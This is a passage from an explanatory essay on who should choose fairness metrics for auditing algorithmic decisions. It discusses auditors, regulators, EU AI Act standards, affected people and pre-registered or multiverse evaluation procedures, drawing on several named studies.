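- They kept every racial group in the test data, or dropped the groups they had already dropped from training.
- They tested on everyone, or on one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles or US citizens.

This gave 28 ways to score each model. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.8%, the scores ranged from 0 to 1. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 when Simson and colleagues used all the data and compared every group, but they could get a perfect 0 by changing only the evaluation.

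These figures probably exaggerate how far honest auditors would disagree. The smallest racial group made up only 0.01% of the data, and a group with one or two people in the test data can easily have a rate of 0% or 100%, so some of the largest gaps may be mostly chance. Simson and colleagues also included the option of leaving groups out, which they strongly discourage, and their study covers only one prediction task. But a company that wants a good score has no reason to limit itself to the choices an honest auditor would make. For example, combining all minorities into one group is common and looks innocent, but it can hide poor treatment of one of them. If the company could also choose the metric, it would have more ways to get the score it wants.

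### Auditors and regulators

Independent auditors have the technical skill to choose a measure and less to gain from a pass than the developer does. They also see many systems, so they are more likely than a single developer to notice when a measure gives odd results. However, nobody has given them authority to decide which errors the public should tolerate. Their independence can also be limited. New York employers commission their own bias audits, so an auditor known for strict measures might lose business.

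A regulator has a public mandate and can announce one measure for everybody before any company submits results. But it has to choose for uses it can't foresee, and the measure is hard to change, so mistakes can last for years. New York City's change from mean scores to the median corrected one fault in its measure and left others.

Jafta and colleagues suggest splitting the work between the two. Their protocol for auditing decisions across neighbourhoods separates "declarations", which require a judgement about values, from computations:

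| What has to be settled | Who settles it |
|---|---|
| Which people count as comparable | Regulator, with experts and affected people |
| What a fair system could look like, including how far outcomes may vary by area | Regulator, before seeing the outcomes |
| Where the protected group lives, and how recorded merit varies by area | Auditor, without using the outcomes |
| How large the disparity is, and how uncertain | Auditor |
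| How the disparity compares with a fair system's in the same population | Auditor |

The auditor then reports the verdict to the regulator together with the declarations behind it.

Deciding whether location may count is an example of a declaration. Jafta and colleagues think it is acceptable for an insurer to charge more for flood cover in a rainy area, because the location reflects a real physical risk, but that a lender should not lower people's credit scores because they live in a poor neighbourhood. Outcome data can't settle either question, since a pattern of refusals may look the same whether or not it has a legitimate cause.

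The regulator has to decide before it sees the outcomes. Otherwise, it could adjust the definition of a fair system until the audit gave the verdict it wanted. Jafta and colleagues suggest recording the declarations in a time-stamped plan, much as medical researchers register a clinical trial. They also want auditors to report the verdicts that slightly different declarations would have produced.

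The division is sensible, but the protocol is unclear about who chooses the measure. In its steps, the auditor calculates the disparity, but a later list of what a regulator should require leaves the choice of measure to the judgement of regulators, experts and affected communities.

Jafta and colleagues' measure counts only differences between neighbourhoods, so a lender could approve one of two equally qualified next-door neighbours and reject the other without adding to its score. Measuring only those differences may be right, but it is a judgement about which unfairness to look for. The protocol also works with other measures, so a regulator could add the measure to its declarations and leave the remaining steps unchanged.

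### Standards for the EU's AI Act

The European Union leaves much of this choice to private bodies. Its AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, and their providers will have to look for possible biases and reduce them. Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds that suit the intended purpose and are set before testing starts, but it does not specify which ones.

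Much of the detail will come from standards that two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has assessed a standard and published a reference to it, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. A measure written into such a standard could therefore matter as much in practice as one written into the Act.

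The European Commission has limited control over the content of the standards. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, told the Commission that its denial of responsibility for the process seemed hard to reconcile with recent case law. The Commission replied that it must monitor the work closely and can decline to endorse a standard. But it called standard-setting private, "market driven and consensus-based", and said it had no power over technical content as long as a standard met the law's requirements. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work, but they do not draft the standards.

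Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that a few large companies dominate the committee. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because the Commission told the group it held no documents showing which organisations the experts belong to.

In February, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described the subject of the draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, as bias that the provider or deployer of a system does not intend, "in line with their specifications". DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, gives a similar scope for a draft dated November. A scope like this gives a company a large say in what counts as bias, because the company's own specification helps to define it. The Act's requirements still limit what a specification can excuse.

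An existing European document on bias, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), has separate sections on equalized odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality. An auditor's answer could depend on which of these they used. In its original request, which *Standardised bias* reproduces in part, the Commission asked for standards that reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This is little help in choosing a measure, because researchers have not agreed on which to use.

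Critics may also have little time to object. To finish the AI standards sooner, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the public enquiry goes well. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. Even a correct objection to a measure might therefore not affect the first standard that companies use.

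Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for public bodies that enforce equality law, lists "ambiguity in thresholds" and the fit between fairness measures and the law among the open challenges.

### People affected by the decisions

The people a system judges suffer from its errors and may notice harms that neither the developer nor the regulator has thought of, which is the best reason to give them a say in choosing the measure. Researchers tried to do this in two recent studies.

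Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, recruited 30 people with no AI training and showed them a model that rated loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Each participant chose the features, such as age or gender, on which the model should treat people fairly. For each feature, they picked one of eight fairness metrics or described their own, and said how much unfairness they would accept. Sessions averaged nearly two hours.

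Four participants judged the model by the information it used rather than by its results, so Luo and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. The other 26 participants produced 128 feature-metric pairs. Only six of these participants used the same metric throughout, while the other 20 used two to four.

Participants most often chose counterfactual fairness (31 times), which tests whether a person's result would change if only one feature, such as their age, were different. They described their own metric 28 times, usually by combining existing ones. Nobody chose demographic parity, the goal that New York's audits and the four-fifths rule are based on.

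A regulator that wrote a single metric into law would therefore disappoint most of these people. Replacing TV with another divergence measure would not satisfy them either, because their favourite metric compares each person's result with the one that person would have got with a different age or gender, rather than comparing one group's results with another's.

Participants also set strict pass marks. For the most popular pairings of features with existing metrics, average tolerances ranged from 3.2% to 6%, whereas experts often use 10% or 20%. But participants faced no consequences for being strict in this exercise, and they may not have allowed for sampling error. If a perfectly fair model approved 70% of applicants and an auditor tested it on 100 men and 100 women, the gap in approval rates would exceed 3.2 percentage points about 60% of the time.

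The sample was also small and unusual. All but one of the 30 had a degree, and only three were over 40. Ten of the 26 changed their priorities between features by the end of the session, which suggests their views were still forming.

Nine participants said that understanding the metrics took a lot of time and effort. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (September 2026), Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues tested such understanding directly by giving 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard that showed how a job-matching system treated different groups. The dashboard presented four fairness metrics and a combined score, and users could change the weight of each metric.

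Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the group that the system treated worst on a feature of their choice. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong. The median score on a quiz about how the dashboard and its metrics worked was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. People with higher scores were not significantly better at finding the worst-treated group, but those who spent longer on the task were.

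People also judged their own understanding poorly. Their self-rated understanding of the dashboard correlated more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51) than with their quiz scores (0.26). The human-resources employees did no better than the job seekers.

The quiz was hard, and participants had used the tool for only about 17 minutes. About 72% of the marks involved the dashboard's combined score, while 16% came from questions that asked directly about the metrics' definitions. The results show that a short session is not enough preparation for choosing a metric, but they leave open whether lay people could learn to choose one.

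Experts can make mistakes too. Verheyden and colleagues cite the belief that a high impact ratio means a system is fair as an example of a lay misunderstanding. That belief is correct by their own definition, in which values below 0.8 suggest discrimination.

They recommend checking people's understanding before giving weight to their opinions. This would stop a confident but mistaken participant from dominating a discussion. It could also shift influence towards people who are good at quizzes, when the point of consulting affected people is that they know what it is like to live with the errors.

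It may be better to ask residents about consequences than about formulas. One participant in Luo and colleagues' study said age was "a question of treating people the same", which is a clear instruction even if the speaker couldn't define a metric. An auditor could ask residents whether the town should worry more about overlooking people who feel unsafe or about sending help to people who don't need it, then choose a measure to match. But this makes the technician an intermediary again, and Luo and colleagues warn that intermediaries can add their own biases. The auditor can reduce that risk by showing residents a few worked cases and asking whether the verdicts match what they meant.

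### People who use the results

Someone with a decision to make can often derive a measure from what each error would cost, as the town council did with its need scores. No other candidate can give such a definite reason for a measure, and the result is in units that the user already understands. (Calibration decision loss applies the same idea to every possible user of a forecast at once.)

Letting a system's user choose the measure works best when the user bears all the losses, which is not the case in lending. Suppose a default costs a bank ten times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. A measure based on the bank's losses would count ten such refusals the same as one default, however much the refusals harmed the applicants. It also would not show whether most of the refusals fell on one group.

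The users of one system can also have different needs. Model B suits a newspaper that counts residents who feel safe, but not a researcher who studies those who feel very safe. Each could choose a measure for their own use, but somebody would still have to decide whose use a public verdict on Model B should reflect.

### Procedures for making the choice

Since every candidate has a serious weakness, the rules under which they choose may matter as much as who they are.

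Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose a written justification with two stages. The auditor starts with a broad concept such as fairness, asks what the concept is for, and picks the interpretation that best serves that function in the case at hand. The auditor then breaks that interpretation into measurable parts and justifies the weight of each. For the town, the concept might be faithful representation. If that means every view residents hold should appear, the auditor would choose KL, but if it means the council should get average need right, the auditor would choose a Wasserstein distance based on the need scores.

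Requiring auditors to justify their measure would stop them from choosing one out of habit or, as Elle did for reward models, for its popularity. It would also give critics stated reasons to challenge. But a company with good lawyers could write a persuasive justification for whichever measure suits it. Even the loan example relies on Rawls's influence to support his view, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that it doesn't defend the view itself.

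Anyone who justifies a measure should also state what it leaves out. Hiring by lottery would give every group the same selection rate, but most people would call it unfair because it ignores merit.

Fixing the measure before anyone sees the audit data stops people from trying several and keeping the most favourable. This does not help if the person who chooses the measure already knows what the results will be. For example, a company that has privately tested Model C knows that the model never says "not at all safe", and can propose Wasserstein distance before the measure is fixed. The measure should therefore be chosen by someone who has not seen the results or does not gain from them. Once the measure is public, companies can also design systems to do well on it and neglect everything else.

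A choice made in advance can also turn out badly for innocent reasons. Jafta and colleagues found that a definition of a fair system that works for small samples may flag too many fair systems in large samples. A plan can let the auditor change the measure in such cases, provided the auditor records the reason and still reports the original result.

Reporting several measures makes a bad result harder to hide, but a verdict still requires a rule for combining them. With a tolerance of 0.09, for example, only Model A passes if models must pass on both TV and scaled Wasserstein distance, but all three pass if either is enough. Whoever writes that rule has as much power over the verdict as someone who chooses a single measure.

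A model can in principle pass every measure if they all use the same target, because matching it exactly gives a score of zero on each. If the measures have different targets, passing them all may be impossible. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point to proofs that a system can almost never satisfy all the common fairness criteria at once. For example, if a regulator required both equal approval rates and equal error rates, every lender in the country could fail.

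Simson and colleagues go further and recommend reporting the results of every plausible way of evaluating a system, which they call a multiverse analysis. This takes little work for a finished model, because the auditor only has to score the same outputs again. Readers can then see whether a good score is typical or depends on one convenient choice. On the crime question, they would learn that the order of the three models is unsettled, which they could not learn from any single measure.

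The method can also be abused. A company could run the analysis privately to find its most flattering score, a use that Simson and colleagues explicitly reject. The choice of which evaluations count as plausible also affects the result. Leaving one off the list hides its result, while adding poor ones can widen the range until the verdict on every system looks uncertain. Counting how many evaluations support each verdict does not help, because ten Wasserstein distances with slightly different spacings should not count for more than one KL divergence. As with a single measure, someone with no stake in the verdict should therefore fix the list before the scores come in.
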